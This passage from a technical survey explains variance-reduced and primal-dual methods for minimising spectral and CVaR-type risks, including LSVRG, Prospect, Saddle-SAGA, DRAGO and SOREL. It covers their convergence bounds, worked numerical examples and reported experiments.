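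Curi and colleagues instead changed which examples SGD draws. Their adaptive method for CVaR trains a sampler alongside the model so that it draws examples in the tail more often. The method uses determinantal point processes, probability models for choosing subsets. It performed better in practice than learning the threshold by SGD, but its worst-case computation grows roughly as $n/\varepsilon^2$, like that of a full-batch method.

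The table compares how many gradient evaluations each method needs for convex losses. It leaves out constants and logarithms and sets $G$, $R$ and $B$ to 1. The last column evaluates the CVaR formulas at $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ to illustrate the scaling, not to predict how many evaluations a real run would need. The lower bounds apply to methods that use only randomly sampled examples, so a method that also makes full passes through a small dataset can need fewer evaluations.

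| Method | CVaR | χ² penalty | χ² constraint | CVaR example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | $n\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $n\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $n\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Mini-batches, any convex losses | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\nu^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $(1+\rho)\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^9$ |
| Mini-batches, smooth losses with regular quantiles | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\nu^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $10^5$ |
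| SGD on the dual formula | $\alpha^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\nu^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | no guarantee | $10^6$ |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\nu^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\varepsilon^{-3}$, with doubling | $10^5$ |
| Ball-oracle acceleration | $n\varepsilon^{-2/3} + \varepsilon^{-2}$ | $n\varepsilon^{-2/3} + \varepsilon^{-2}$ | $n\varepsilon^{-2/3} + \varepsilon^{-2}$ | $2 \times 10^7$ |
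| Lower bound | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\nu^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\rho\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $10^5$ |

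## Prospect: reducing bias and variance on a fixed training set

The lower bound of order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ for CVaR applies to methods that access the losses only through random draws, so each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many draws. On a fixed training set, a method can do much better because it revisits the same $n$ examples. Late in training, the parameters move little between two visits to an example, so the gradient from the last visit is still nearly right. The method then only has to estimate the small change since that visit, and the noise shrinks as these changes do. The method can therefore converge to the exact minimiser with a fixed step size, and each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of passes over the data.

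According to *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024), convergence rates are usually slower because a method treats every draw as new or because the objective has kinks. A positive shift cost $\nu$ removes the kinks, so the methods in this section focus on reusing information from earlier visits to the same examples.

### SAGA and SVRG for the plain average

Variance reduction began with ERM. SAGA, which Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien published in 2014, stores the latest gradient $g_i$ of every example. At each step it draws an example $i$ uniformly, moves against

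$$v = \nabla \ell_i(w) - g_i + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n g_j,$$

and replaces $g_i$ with the new gradient. The stored gradient and the average cancel in expectation, so $v$ is unbiased however old the table is. SVRG, which Johnson and Zhang published in 2013, keeps a checkpoint $\bar w$ instead of a table and recomputes $g_i = \nabla\ell_i(\bar w)$ when it needs it. That saves memory, but each step takes two gradient evaluations and each new checkpoint takes a full pass.

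Two examples with targets 0 and 10 and loss $(w-y)^2/2$ show the effect. At the minimum, $w = 5$, a plain stochastic gradient is either 5 or −5, so SGD with a fixed step size never settles. If SAGA filled its table at $w = 4$, the stored gradients are 4 and −6, with average −1. Its estimate at $w = 5$ is then $5 - 4 - 1 = 0$ for one example and $-5 + 6 - 1 = 0$ for the other. For smooth, strongly convex problems, methods of this kind need on the order of $(n + \kappa)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gradient evaluations. The condition number $\kappa = 1 + L/\mu$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible curvature of a loss plus its ridge penalty.

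In a robust objective, the worst-case weights $q_i^*$ replace $1/n$. If these weights were known, $n q_i^* \nabla\ell_i(w)$ would be an unbiased gradient estimate from a single uniform draw of $i$. They are not, so a method must also keep some record of the losses or the weights.

### LSVRG and its frozen weights

Mehta and colleagues adapted SVRG to spectral risks in 2022 under the name LSVRG. It works in epochs:

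1. Compute all $n$ losses at the checkpoint $\bar w$ and find the worst-case weights $\lambda_i$.
2. Compute the weighted gradient $\bar g = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla\ell_i(\bar w)$.
3. For the next $N$ steps, draw $i$ uniformly and move against $n\lambda_i\nabla\ell_i(w) - n\lambda_i\nabla\ell_i(\bar w) + \bar g$, plus the ridge gradient $\mu w$.

The usual choice is $N = n$. An epoch then takes $3n$ gradient evaluations, $n$ at the checkpoint and two per step.

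The average of the estimate in step 3, leaving out the ridge term, is $\sum_i \lambda_i\nabla\ell_i(w)$. This is the right gradient for the weights at the checkpoint, not for the weights at $w$. The bias is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\lambda_i - q_i^*(w)\big)\nabla\ell_i(w),$$

which is zero at the start of an epoch and generally grows as $w$ moves away from the checkpoint. In a long epoch, LSVRG nearly minimises a weighted average whose weights are out of date. It then recomputes the weights at the new point and may overshoot in the opposite direction.

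Suppose there are two examples with targets −1 and 1, loss $(w-y)^2/2$ and a χ² penalty with no other limit on the weights. By symmetry, the robust objective has its minimum at $w = 0$. At any other $w$, the worst-case weights are $\frac12(1 + w/\nu)$ on the target −1 and $\frac12(1 - w/\nu)$ on the target 1, as long as both are non-negative. With those weights frozen, the minimiser is $-w/\nu$, so each complete epoch flips the sign of $w$ and divides its size by $\nu$. With $\nu = 4$, the checkpoints are 0.8, −0.2, 0.05 and so on, approaching zero. With $\nu = 0.5$, they are 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 1. From then on, all the weight moves from one example to the other at every checkpoint, and $w$ alternates between −1 and 1.

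The convergence proof for LSVRG limits this feedback. An error in $w$ changes the losses and hence the weights, and the error in the weights moves the next minimiser. One round multiplies the distance from the solution by at most

$$\delta = \frac{G^2}{\mu\nu}$$

for the χ² penalty, where each loss is $G$-Lipschitz. The theorem requires $\delta \le 1/4$, or $\nu \ge 4G^2/\mu$, which leaves some room for the error of an epoch that stops before reaching the minimiser. Under this condition the expected distance at least halves in every epoch of $4(n + 8\kappa')$ steps, where $\kappa' = 1 + n\sigma_n L/\mu$. In the two-example problem, each loss is a straight line of slope ±1 plus a shared $w^2/2$, so $G = \mu = 1$. The ratio $\delta$ is then $1/\nu$, exactly the factor found above.

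According to the comparison in *DRAGO*, LSVRG has no known guarantee at small $\nu$. It can still converge there, because small steps or short epochs weaken the feedback. If each epoch in the example moves $w$ only a fifth of the way to the frozen minimiser, then at $\nu = 0.5$ the epoch multiplies $w$ by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, so the method converges.

Shorter epochs take more computation. When Mehta and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of 20,000 wildlife photographs, epochs of length $n$ worsened the bias, so they cut the epoch to 100 steps. By the count above, about 20,000 of every 20,200 gradient evaluations are then used for the checkpoint.

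In their regression tests, which had no shift cost, LSVRG converged linearly on the 2-extremile and the exponential spectral risk, but on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ it was as slow as SGD. The order of the losses had not settled after 64 epochs. This matters far more under CVaR, where a swap at the edge of the tail moves a weight of $2/n$, compared with $2/n^2$ under the 2-extremile.

### One step of Prospect

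Prospect, which Mehta and colleagues introduced in 2023, updates its weights at every step. It keeps three tables with one entry per example:

- $l_i$, the most recently computed loss;
- $g_i$, a stored gradient, including the ridge term $\mu w$;
- $\rho_i$, the weight the example had when the method stored $g_i$. (This is not the radius $\rho$.)

It also keeps the sum $\bar g = \sum_j \rho_j g_j$ and the weights $q$ that are the worst case for the losses in the table. One pass through the data at the starting point fills everything in. Each iteration then does the following, with all new entries computed at the parameters $w$ from before the update:

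1. Draw two examples $i$ and $j$ independently and uniformly.
2. Compute the gradient of example $i$ and form the estimate
$$v = n q_i\big(\nabla\ell_i(w) + \mu w\big) - n\rho_i g_i + \sum_{k=1}^n \rho_k g_k .$$
3. Replace the stored loss $l_j$ with $\ell_j(w)$.
4. Move the parameters to $w - \eta v$.
5. Replace $g_i$ and $\rho_i$ with the gradient and weight from step 2, and correct the sum $\bar g$ for that one change.
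6. Sort and pool the updated loss table to get the new weights $q$.

Drawing $i$ and $j$ separately makes the proof easier. In practice a single draw works about as well, and the experiments below use one.

The loss table removes the bias. Averaged over the draw of $i$, the stored-gradient terms $-n\rho_i g_i$ and $\sum_k\rho_k g_k$ cancel, which leaves $\sum_i q_i\nabla\ell_i(w) + \mu w$. The only error in this average comes from using $q$ instead of the true worst-case weights at $w$. For the χ² penalty, the Lipschitz bound on the weights gives

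$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[v] - \nabla F(w)\big\| \;\le\; \frac{G}{\nu}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(l_i - \ell_i(w)\big)^2}.$$

The bias is therefore at most $G/\nu$ times the typical error in the loss table. As the iterates converge, the stored losses approach the true ones and the bias disappears, whereas mini-batch SGD has no such mechanism for removing its bias.

The stored gradients and weights reduce the variance. The term $n\rho_i g_i$ is a control variate, a noisy quantity with a known average that tends to be high when the estimate is high. Subtracting it and adding back its average removes the noise the two have in common. Near the solution, $\rho_i g_i$ nearly equals $q_i(\nabla\ell_i(w) + \mu w)$, so nearly all the noise cancels, even with a fixed step size. An out-of-date $g_i$ or $\rho_i$ makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

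If all weights stay at $1/n$, the estimate is exactly SAGA's. In the robust case, refreshing one loss can change every entry of $q$, so recomputing $\sum_k q_k g_k$ would mean going through all $n$ stored gradients at every step. The separate table $\rho$ saves time because only one term of $\sum_k\rho_k g_k$ changes per step.

### An iteration by hand

Three training examples have targets 1, 2 and 4, and the loss is $(w-y)^2/2$. The objective is CVaR at $\alpha = 1/2$ with a χ² penalty and $\nu = 6$. The cap on each weight is then 2/3, which no weight reaches here. The squared losses are already strongly convex, so the objective has no ridge penalty.

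At the starting point $w = 0$, the losses are 0.5, 2 and 8, with mean 3.5. The formula $3q_i = 1 + (\ell_i - 3.5)/6$ gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1.75. Weighting the gradients −1, −2 and −4 by these values gives $\bar g = (-0.5 - 1.5 - 7)/3 = -3$. The tables are exact at this point, so the first step uses the full gradient −3 whichever example it draws. With a step size of 1/3, it moves $w$ to 1 and leaves the tables unchanged.

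The second iteration is more informative, because the tables now describe $w = 0$ while the parameters are at $w = 1$.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored loss $l_i$ | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Loss at $w = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| $3q_i$ and $3\rho_i$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Stored gradient $g_i$ | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Gradient at $w = 1$ | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| $3q_i\nabla\ell_i(w)$ alone | 0 | −0.75 | −5.25 |
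| Estimate $v$ | −2.5 | −2.25 | −1.25 |

The last two rows both average −2. The stored gradients reduce the variance from 5.4 to 0.29 without changing this average. The true gradient at $w = 1$ is −1.74, so the outdated losses cause a bias of −0.26.

Suppose the method draws $i = 2$ and $j = 3$. The estimate is

$$v = 0.75\times(-1) - 0.75\times(-2) - 3 = -2.25,$$

and the parameters move to $1 + 2.25/3 = 1.75$. The stored loss of example 3 falls from 8 to 4.5. The table now reads 0.5, 2 and 4.5, and the new values of $3q_i$ are 0.69, 0.94 and 1.36. The stored gradient of example 2 becomes −1, its stored weight stays the same, and $\bar g$ changes from −3 to −2.75.

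At the new point, the true gradient is −0.80. With the refreshed weights, the next estimate averages −0.93, a bias of −0.13. With the old weights, it would have averaged −1.25, a bias of −0.45. A single refresh can instead make the weights worse. If the method had drawn $j = 2$, that example's loss would have fallen from 2 to 0.5 and raised the weight of example 3, which was already too high. These errors shrink as the method refreshes the other entries. The iterates approach the minimiser at $w = 2.38$, slightly above the ERM solution of 2.33.

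### The convergence theorem

The theorem for Prospect assumes that every loss is convex, $G$-Lipschitz and $L$-smooth, and that $\mu$ and $\nu$ are positive. Under these assumptions, Prospect converges linearly for every positive $\nu$ if the step size is small enough. How fast it converges depends on two condition numbers:

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{L}{\mu}, \qquad \kappa_\sigma = n\sigma_n .$$

The first is the same as for ERM. The second is the ratio of the largest weight in the spectrum to a uniform weight. It is 1 for ERM, $1/\alpha$ for CVaR, just under 2 for the 2-extremile, about 1.6 for the exponential spectrum with $\gamma = 1$, and $n$ for the maximum loss.

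If $\nu \ge 8G^2/\mu$ in the χ² scaling used here, the step size $\eta = 1/(12\mu(1+\kappa)\kappa_\sigma)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|w^{(t)} - w^\star\|^2 \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_n} + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\Big)\, e^{-t/\tau}\, \|w^{(0)} - w^\star\|^2, \qquad \tau = 2\max\{n,\; 24\,\kappa_\sigma(\kappa+1)\}.$$

Prospect therefore needs on the order of $(n + \kappa\kappa_\sigma)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, the same rate as LSVRG. With the KL penalty, the condition is $n$ times stricter, $\nu \ge 8nG^2/\mu$.

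The number $n$ appears in $\tau$ because the method refreshes one random entry per step. Let $z_i$ be the parameters at which it last computed $l_i$, and let $T$ be the sum of the squared distances $\|z_i - w^\star\|^2$. One step changes this table error to

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{new}}] = \Big(1 - \frac1n\Big)T + \|w - w^\star\|^2 .$$

Old errors in the table fade over about $n$ steps, and the current error of $w$ adds a new one. The proof adds multiples of the table errors to the squared distance of $w$ from the solution and shows that the total shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/\tau$ per step. As in LSVRG, $\nu$ must be large because errors in the losses feed back through the weights with strength $\delta = G^2/(\mu\nu)$, and the fast rate requires $\delta \le 1/8$.

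For smaller $\nu$, the proof must also track how far $w$ has moved since each refresh. It uses a much smaller step size, so that the loss table can keep up with the parameters. *DRAGO* tabulates the resulting bound with a shift cost $n$ times the χ² one used here. After conversion it is of order

$$n\,\max\big\{\delta + \kappa\kappa_\sigma,\;\; n\kappa^2\delta^2,\;\; \delta^3\big\}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

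steps. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\kappa = 100$ and $\kappa_\sigma = 2$, the fast rate is 1,200 steps times the logarithm, leaving out constants. At $\delta = 1$ the slow bound is ten billion. Full-batch gradient descent has a bound of order $n(\kappa + \delta)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is only about 100,000 gradient evaluations times the logarithm. On paper, then, Prospect is far worse than the simplest exact method when $\nu$ is small.

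The slow bound is probably very loose. At $\delta = 1/8$, where the two regimes meet, it is about 160 million in the same example, compared with 1,200 just on the other side, although the objective doesn't change abruptly there. The result is still useful because it shows that, with a small enough step size, Prospect avoids the endless cycling that can occur with LSVRG.

Mehta and colleagues also analyse a variant that works with a smaller shift cost. It draws example $i$ with probability $q_i$ and replaces the gradient step with a proximal step, which minimises the example's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current point. For the χ² penalty, a shift cost of $2G^2/(\mu\sqrt n)$ is always enough for the variant's linear rate, but that rate depends on $\sigma_n/\sigma_1$. This ratio is about 2.7 for the exponential spectrum with $\gamma = 1$ and $2n - 1$ for the 2-extremile. For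 CVaR, $\sigma_1 = 0$, so the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no rate.

### Cost and memory per step

Prospect evaluates one gradient and one loss per step, computing them together if $i = j$. Only one stored loss changes, so the algorithm moves that entry to its new rank instead of sorting the whole table again. Pooling and converting the results to weights still takes $O(n)$ operations. With $d$ parameters, a step takes $O(n + d)$ operations.

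| Method | Gradient evaluations | Finding the weights | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD | $m$ per step | $m$ losses, every step | none |
| LSVRG | 2 per step and $n$ per epoch | $n$ losses, once per epoch | checkpoint, one gradient, $n$ weights |
| Prospect | 1 per step | $n$ stored losses, every step | $n$ gradients, $n$ losses, $n$ weights |
| Full batch | $n$ per step | $n$ losses, every step | none |

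Counts of gradient evaluations leave out the work of finding the weights. Over $n$ steps, Prospect performs on the order of $n^2$ operations to find them. For 7,654 examples this is about 59 million operations, which is little work for a computer, but for the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet it is 1.4 trillion. Mehta and colleagues compiled these routines to machine code, which cut running times by roughly 50% to 60%.

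The gradient table holds $nd$ numbers in general. For a linear model with a single output, each loss gradient is a scalar multiple of the example's feature vector, so a program that handles the ridge term separately can store one number per example. This does not work for a neural network, whose table would be as large as $n$ copies of the model.

### Passes needed in the experiments

Mehta and colleagues compared Prospect with four other methods on the five regression datasets and three spectral risks for which mini-batch SGD failed to converge. The datasets cover the resistance of sailing yachts (244 examples), the energy use of buildings (614), the strength of concrete (824), the kin8nm benchmark (6,553) and the output of a power plant (7,654). The ridge penalty was $\mu = 1/n$, and the shift cost was 2 in the χ² scaling used here.

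The competitors were SGD, stochastic regularised dual averaging, LSVRG with epochs of $n$ steps, and Saddle-SAGA. Stochastic regularised dual averaging steps according to the average of all past gradients. Like SGD, it has mini-batch bias and failed to converge. Saddle-SAGA updates both the weights and the parameters by variance-reduced gradient steps. The comparison counted passes, defined as the number of evaluations of a loss and its gradient, divided by $n$.

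Prospect converged linearly on all fifteen problems and was at least as fast as LSVRG and Saddle-SAGA, often much faster. It reached a relative error of $10^{-8}$ in half as many passes as LSVRG for CVaR on the concrete data and for the 2-extremile on the power-plant data. For the exponential risk on the yacht data, Saddle-SAGA took 64 passes to reach the precision that Prospect reached in 40.

These runs fall far outside the range where the fast rate applies. With $\mu = 1/n$, the theorem requires a shift cost of at least $8nG^2$, which is about 2,000 for the yacht data if $G = 1$, but the experiments used 2. Squared loss is also not Lipschitz unless the parameters stay in a bounded region. Even if the fast rate applied, it would be pessimistic. With $L = 1$ and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, $\tau$ is about $96n$, so the theorem guarantees only that the squared distance falls by a factor of $e$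 every 96 passes.

Prospect's advantage over LSVRG may come partly from making fewer evaluations per step. An epoch of $n$ LSVRG steps uses three passes, while $n$ Prospect steps can use one if a single evaluation updates both the loss and gradient tables. Prospect could therefore show a twofold saving in passes even if the two methods made equal progress per step. Counting passes also leaves out Prospect's extra work on the weights, so it does not show which method finishes first.

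The methods differed more on other tasks. LSVRG failed to converge when predicting hospital readmission for diabetes patients, and Saddle-SAGA failed to converge when predicting incomes from American census data. Prospect converged rapidly on both tasks. On two larger classification problems, one with 10,000 product reviews and the other with 20,000 wildlife photographs, Prospect and Saddle-SAGA got closer to the minimum of the training objective than LSVRG did.

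Mehta and colleagues suspect that LSVRG's checkpoints become stale over such long epochs. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because LSVRG's weights are on average $n/2$ steps old in an epoch of $n$ steps, whereas a randomly refreshed entry in Prospect's loss table is on average about $n$ steps old. The bigger difference may be that Prospect adjusts its weights a little at every step, while LSVRG holds them fixed for an epoch and then changes them all at once, as in the two-example problem where $w$ never settled.

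## Primal-dual methods and objectives without a penalty

Prospect and LSVRG both set the weights directly to the worst case for their stored losses. A primal-dual method instead treats $q$ as a second set of variables and updates it gradually. Each round takes a descent step in $w$ on the penalised weighted loss plus the ridge penalty, and an ascent step in $q$ on the same function, followed by a projection of $q$ back onto the uncertainty set. The goal is a saddle point $(w^\star, q^\star)$, where no change to $w$ alone lowers the function and no change to $q$ alone raises it.

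Both steps have simple stochastic versions. Apart from the penalty, the gradient in $q$ is the vector of losses. We can estimate this vector without bias by drawing one example uniformly at random, multiplying its loss by $n$, and setting all other entries to zero. Namkoong and Duchi developed stochastic methods of this kind for f-divergence sets in 2016.

The estimates of the list of losses are noisy. For the five losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, drawing the last example gives the estimate (0, 0, 0, 0, 50). The squared length of such estimates averages 650, while that of the true list is 130. The noise is just as large at the saddle point as anywhere else, so the steps have to shrink, and Mehta and colleagues group the 2016 method with those whose computation grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

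### Saddle-SAGA and its two step sizes

Saddle-SAGA, which Palaniappan and Bach proposed in 2016, applies variance reduction to both players. For $w$ it uses the same kind of estimate as Prospect. For $q$ it keeps a table of losses $l$, draws an example $i$, and estimates the full list as

$$l + n\big(\ell_i(w) - l_i\big)e_i,$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If the table holds the five losses above and the last has really fallen to 9.8, drawing that example changes its entry from 10 to 9. The correction is five times too large because the method makes it only one time in five. As the table becomes accurate, the noise disappears.

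The variables $w$ and $q$ have very different scales, since a typical weight in $q$ is about $1/n$. Mehta and colleagues therefore gave the method separate step sizes, which leaves a second one to tune. In their experiments, the step for $q$ was $10n$ times smaller than the step for $w$. They also proved a better bound by using the convexity and smoothness of the individual losses. With $\delta = G^2/(\mu\nu)$ and the χ² penalty, the original analysis gives $(n + \delta + n\kappa^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Theirs gives $(n + \kappa\kappa_\sigma + n\delta)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which removes the square on the condition number but multiplies $\delta$ by $n$.

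### DRAGO: random corrections and cyclic refreshes

DRAGO, short for Distributionally Robust Annular Gradient Optimizer, also stores a loss, a gradient and a weight for every example. It divides the data into $n/b$ blocks of $b$ examples. Each iteration does the following:

1. Draw a random block and estimate the gradient in $w$. The estimate is the weighted sum of all stored gradients plus $n/b$ times the error of that sum on the block.
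2. Use this estimate, $v$, to update $w$.
3. Go to the next block in a fixed cyclic order and store its losses and gradients at the new $w$.
4. Draw another random block, estimate the full list of losses in the same way, and move $q$ upwards with a penalty for leaving its previous value.
5. Store the new weights of the cyclic block.

The exact formulas also shrink each correction slightly and compare it with the tables from one iteration earlier, so that terms in the proof cancel from one step to the next.

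The unusual part is the update of $w$:

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \Big\{ a\, v\cdot w + \frac{a\mu}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{C\mu}{2}\|w - w_{t-1}\|^2 + \frac{c\mu}{2}\sum_{s=t-n/b}^{t-2}\|w - w_s\|^2 \Big\}.$$

A standard proximal step has only the first three terms. The last term pulls $w$ towards all the iterates from the latest cycle, not just the previous iterate. The values of $a$, $C$ and $c$ change over time, but one hyperparameter determines them all. If $w$ is unconstrained, the minimiser has a closed form, which is a weighted average of the origin and these iterates, minus a multiple of $v$.

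The extra term works together with the cyclic order. Under random refreshes, about 37% of entries are still untouched after $n$ single draws, and a few stay old for much longer. A cycle guarantees that every entry comes from one of the last $n/b$ iterates. If the method stored a block at $w_s$, each of its losses is off by at most $G\|w - w_s\|$, and so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_i(w) - l_i\big)^2 \le \frac{bG^2}{n}\sum_s \|w - w_s\|^2 .$$

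The update penalises almost exactly the distances that make the table wrong.

With the χ² scaling used here, Mehta and colleagues prove that DRAGO needs on the order of

$$\Big(\frac nb + \frac{\kappa_{\mathcal Q}L}{\mu} + \frac nb\sqrt{\delta}\Big)\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

iterations for every positive $\nu$. The $n/b$ term is the length of one cycle. In the middle term, $L/\mu$ measures how unevenly the losses curve, and $\kappa_{\mathcal Q}$, the largest allowed weight relative to a uniform one, measures how far a single example can dominate. The last term is the cost of the feedback between $w$ and $q$. It grows only with the square root of $\delta$, so cutting the shift cost by a factor of 100 multiplies this term by 10.

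The table gives the values of the bounds for the χ² penalty at $n = 1{,}000$, $\kappa = 100$ and $\kappa_\sigma = 2$, leaving out constants and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | $n(\kappa + \delta)$ | 101,000 | 200,000 |
| Prospect, small $\nu$ | $n\max\{\delta + \kappa\kappa_\sigma,\, n\kappa^2\delta^2,\, \delta^3\}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ |
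| Saddle-SAGA, original analysis | $n + \delta + n\kappa^2$ | $10^7$ | $10^7$ |
| Saddle-SAGA, two step sizes | $n + \kappa\kappa_\sigma + n\delta$ | 2,200 | 101,200 |
| DRAGO, $b = 1$ | $n + \kappa\kappa_\sigma + n\sqrt\delta$ | 2,200 | 11,200 |

The table suggests that gradual weight updates are much easier to analyse when the penalty is weak, but its figures are a poor guide to which method is fastest. Prospect has by far the worst bound for small $\nu$, yet it was at least as fast as Saddle-SAGA on all fifteen regression problems in the previous section.

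### What DRAGO covers and what a step costs

The guarantee for Prospect covers spectral sets. DRAGO accepts any closed, convex set of weights that contains the uniform weights, provided the worst-case weights for a given list of losses can be computed efficiently, so it also covers sets with a divergence radius, for example. It does not handle Wasserstein balls in general, although the problem can be reformulated to fit for some generalised linear models.

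The iteration bound is larger for some uncertainty sets than for others. For CVaR, $\kappa_{\mathcal Q}$ is at most $1/\alpha$. Mehta and colleagues also give a constant bound on $\kappa_{\mathcal Q}$ for χ² sets, but with a radius that shrinks as $1/n$. With a fixed radius $\rho$, a single weight can reach $1 + \sqrt{2\rho(n-1)}$ times its uniform value, which is about 142 for $\rho = 1$ and 10,000 examples, and the middle term of the iteration bound grows accordingly.

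Each iteration takes on the order of $n + bd$ operations for a model with $d$ parameters and blocks of $b$ examples. The $n$ term arises because the weights must add up to one, so changing one weight generally changes the rest. Since every iteration already takes $n$ operations, using blocks of $b = n/d$ examples adds little work per iteration and requires far fewer iterations. The total falls from about $n^2$ operations to about $nd$ when the other factors are moderate. Storing the last $n/b$ parameter vectors instead of all $n$ gradients, and recomputing gradients as needed, reduces the memory needed for this storage by a factor of $b$.

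The experiments show the same trade-off. Mehta and colleagues minimised CVaR on six regression datasets with a ridge penalty of $\mu = 1$, much stronger than the $1/n$ used in the Prospect tests. On the kin8nm data, DRAGO with $b = n/d$ reached a relative error of $10^{-7}$ within a second, while LSVRG reached only $10^{-2}$. The same version did badly when measured by gradient evaluations because its blocks are large, with more than 1,900 examples each on the power-plant data. With blocks of 16, DRAGO was comparable with the other methods on that measure.

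They then classified the emotions in 8,000 short texts with a 270-parameter linear model and reduced the shift cost by a factor of 1,000. Within four seconds, DRAGO came close to a relative error of $10^{-5}$, while the errors of SGD and LSVRG were two to three orders of magnitude larger. They compared DRAGO only with these two methods, so the results do not show whether it beats Prospect or Saddle-SAGA.

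### Oscillation at ties

Many users want plain CVaR or a plain spectral risk, with $\nu = 0$. None of the linear rates above hold in this case, because $\delta$ is infinite.

The two-example problem from the previous section, with targets −1 and 1 and loss $(w-y)^2/2$, shows why. If the objective is the maximum loss, the minimum is at $w = 0$, where the two losses are equal. Minimising whichever loss is currently larger sends $w$ back and forth between −1 and 1, as happened to LSVRG at $\nu = 0.5$. *SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) uses this problem to show that a method that alternates between computing the exact weights and taking many descent steps never converges.

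Taking only one gradient step at a time reduces the oscillation but does not stop it. With a fixed step size of 0.1, $w$ eventually alternates between about 0.053 and −0.053. The point $w = 0$ is optimal when each loss has weight one half, but sorting the losses never produces these weights. Such ties are common because lowering the largest loss usually raises others until some are equal.

### SOREL's proximal step on the weights

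SOREL prevents the jumps by penalising the distance from the previous weights instead of the distance from uniform:

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}(\sigma)} \Big\{\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(w_k) - \frac{1}{2s_k}\|q - q_k\|^2\Big\}.$$

This penalty vanishes once the weights stop changing, so it doesn't change the solution. In the two-example problem, a weight step of $s$ adds $sw$ to the weight on target −1. If that weight starts at 0.1, the minimiser is $w = 0.8$. With $s = 0.25$, the weight rises to 0.3 and the new minimiser is 0.4. In the next round, the weight rises to 0.4 and the minimiser falls to 0.2. The error halves each round, and both weights approach one half.

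The full algorithm also extrapolates the losses slightly in the direction of their latest change and penalises movement in $w$. The steps in $q$ and the strength of this penalty both grow over time. For fixed weights, the problem in $w$ is smooth, so SOREL solves it approximately with variance-reduced steps like those of SVRG.

After $K$ weight updates, the expected squared distance from the minimiser is of order $G^2/(\mu^2K^2)$. Reaching a squared distance of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $G/(\mu\sqrt\varepsilon)$ updates. This count matches a known lower bound for full-gradient methods up to a logarithm and improves on the $1/\varepsilon$ of earlier stochastic methods. The proof uses $G$ as a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of losses, which can be $\sqrt n$ times that of a single loss. For CVaR with a fixed $\alpha$, this need not make the rate worse, because the distance between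 any two allowed lists of weights shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

Every weight update requires all $n$ losses. In practice, Ge and Jiang update the weights once per $n$ stochastic steps, so a round needs about as many gradient evaluations as an LSVRG epoch. Each round also needs only one sort and one projection, whereas Prospect runs its pooling at every step.

The SOREL experiments used the five regression datasets from the Prospect experiments, with three spectral risks and no shift cost. SOREL reached the optimum every time, while LSVRG and Prospect often stopped short of it. On the power-plant data, Prospect needed fewer passes than SOREL but much more computing time. The comparison favours SOREL somewhat, because SOREL was tuned over 72 combinations of settings and the other methods over eight step sizes each. The experiments also ran Prospect with $\nu = 0$, which is outside the range covered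 by Prospect's theorem.

### When a small penalty changes nothing

A small positive $\nu$ can sometimes give the exact minimiser of the unpenalised problem. Let $w_0^\star$ be that minimiser, and suppose all the losses there are distinct. Mehta and colleagues prove that the penalised objective has the same minimiser whenever

$$n\nu\,(\sigma_{i+1} - \sigma_i) < \ell_{(i+1)}(w_0^\star) - \ell_{(i)}(w_0^\star) \quad\text{for every } i.$$

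Under this condition the pooling algorithm merges no examples, so the worst-case weights equal the spectrum with or without the penalty. The gradient at $w_0^\star$ is then zero in both problems. If the losses at the optimum were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the condition would hold for the 2-extremile at any $\nu$ below 2.5. For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$, $\nu$ would have to be below 0.4, because the spectrum jumps by 0.5 at the edge of the tail.

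Prospect converges linearly for any positive $\nu$, so under this condition it also converges linearly on the original problem, which is much faster than SOREL's guaranteed rate. Ge and Jiang object that the condition is difficult to verify in practice. It depends on the losses at the unknown solution, and it can fail at every $\nu$. If 0.2 is added to the loss for target −1 in the two-example problem, the maximum loss is smallest at $w = -0.1$, where the losses tie, but the χ²-penalised minimiser is $-0.1/(1+\nu)$, which approaches $-0.1$ only as $\nu \to 0$.

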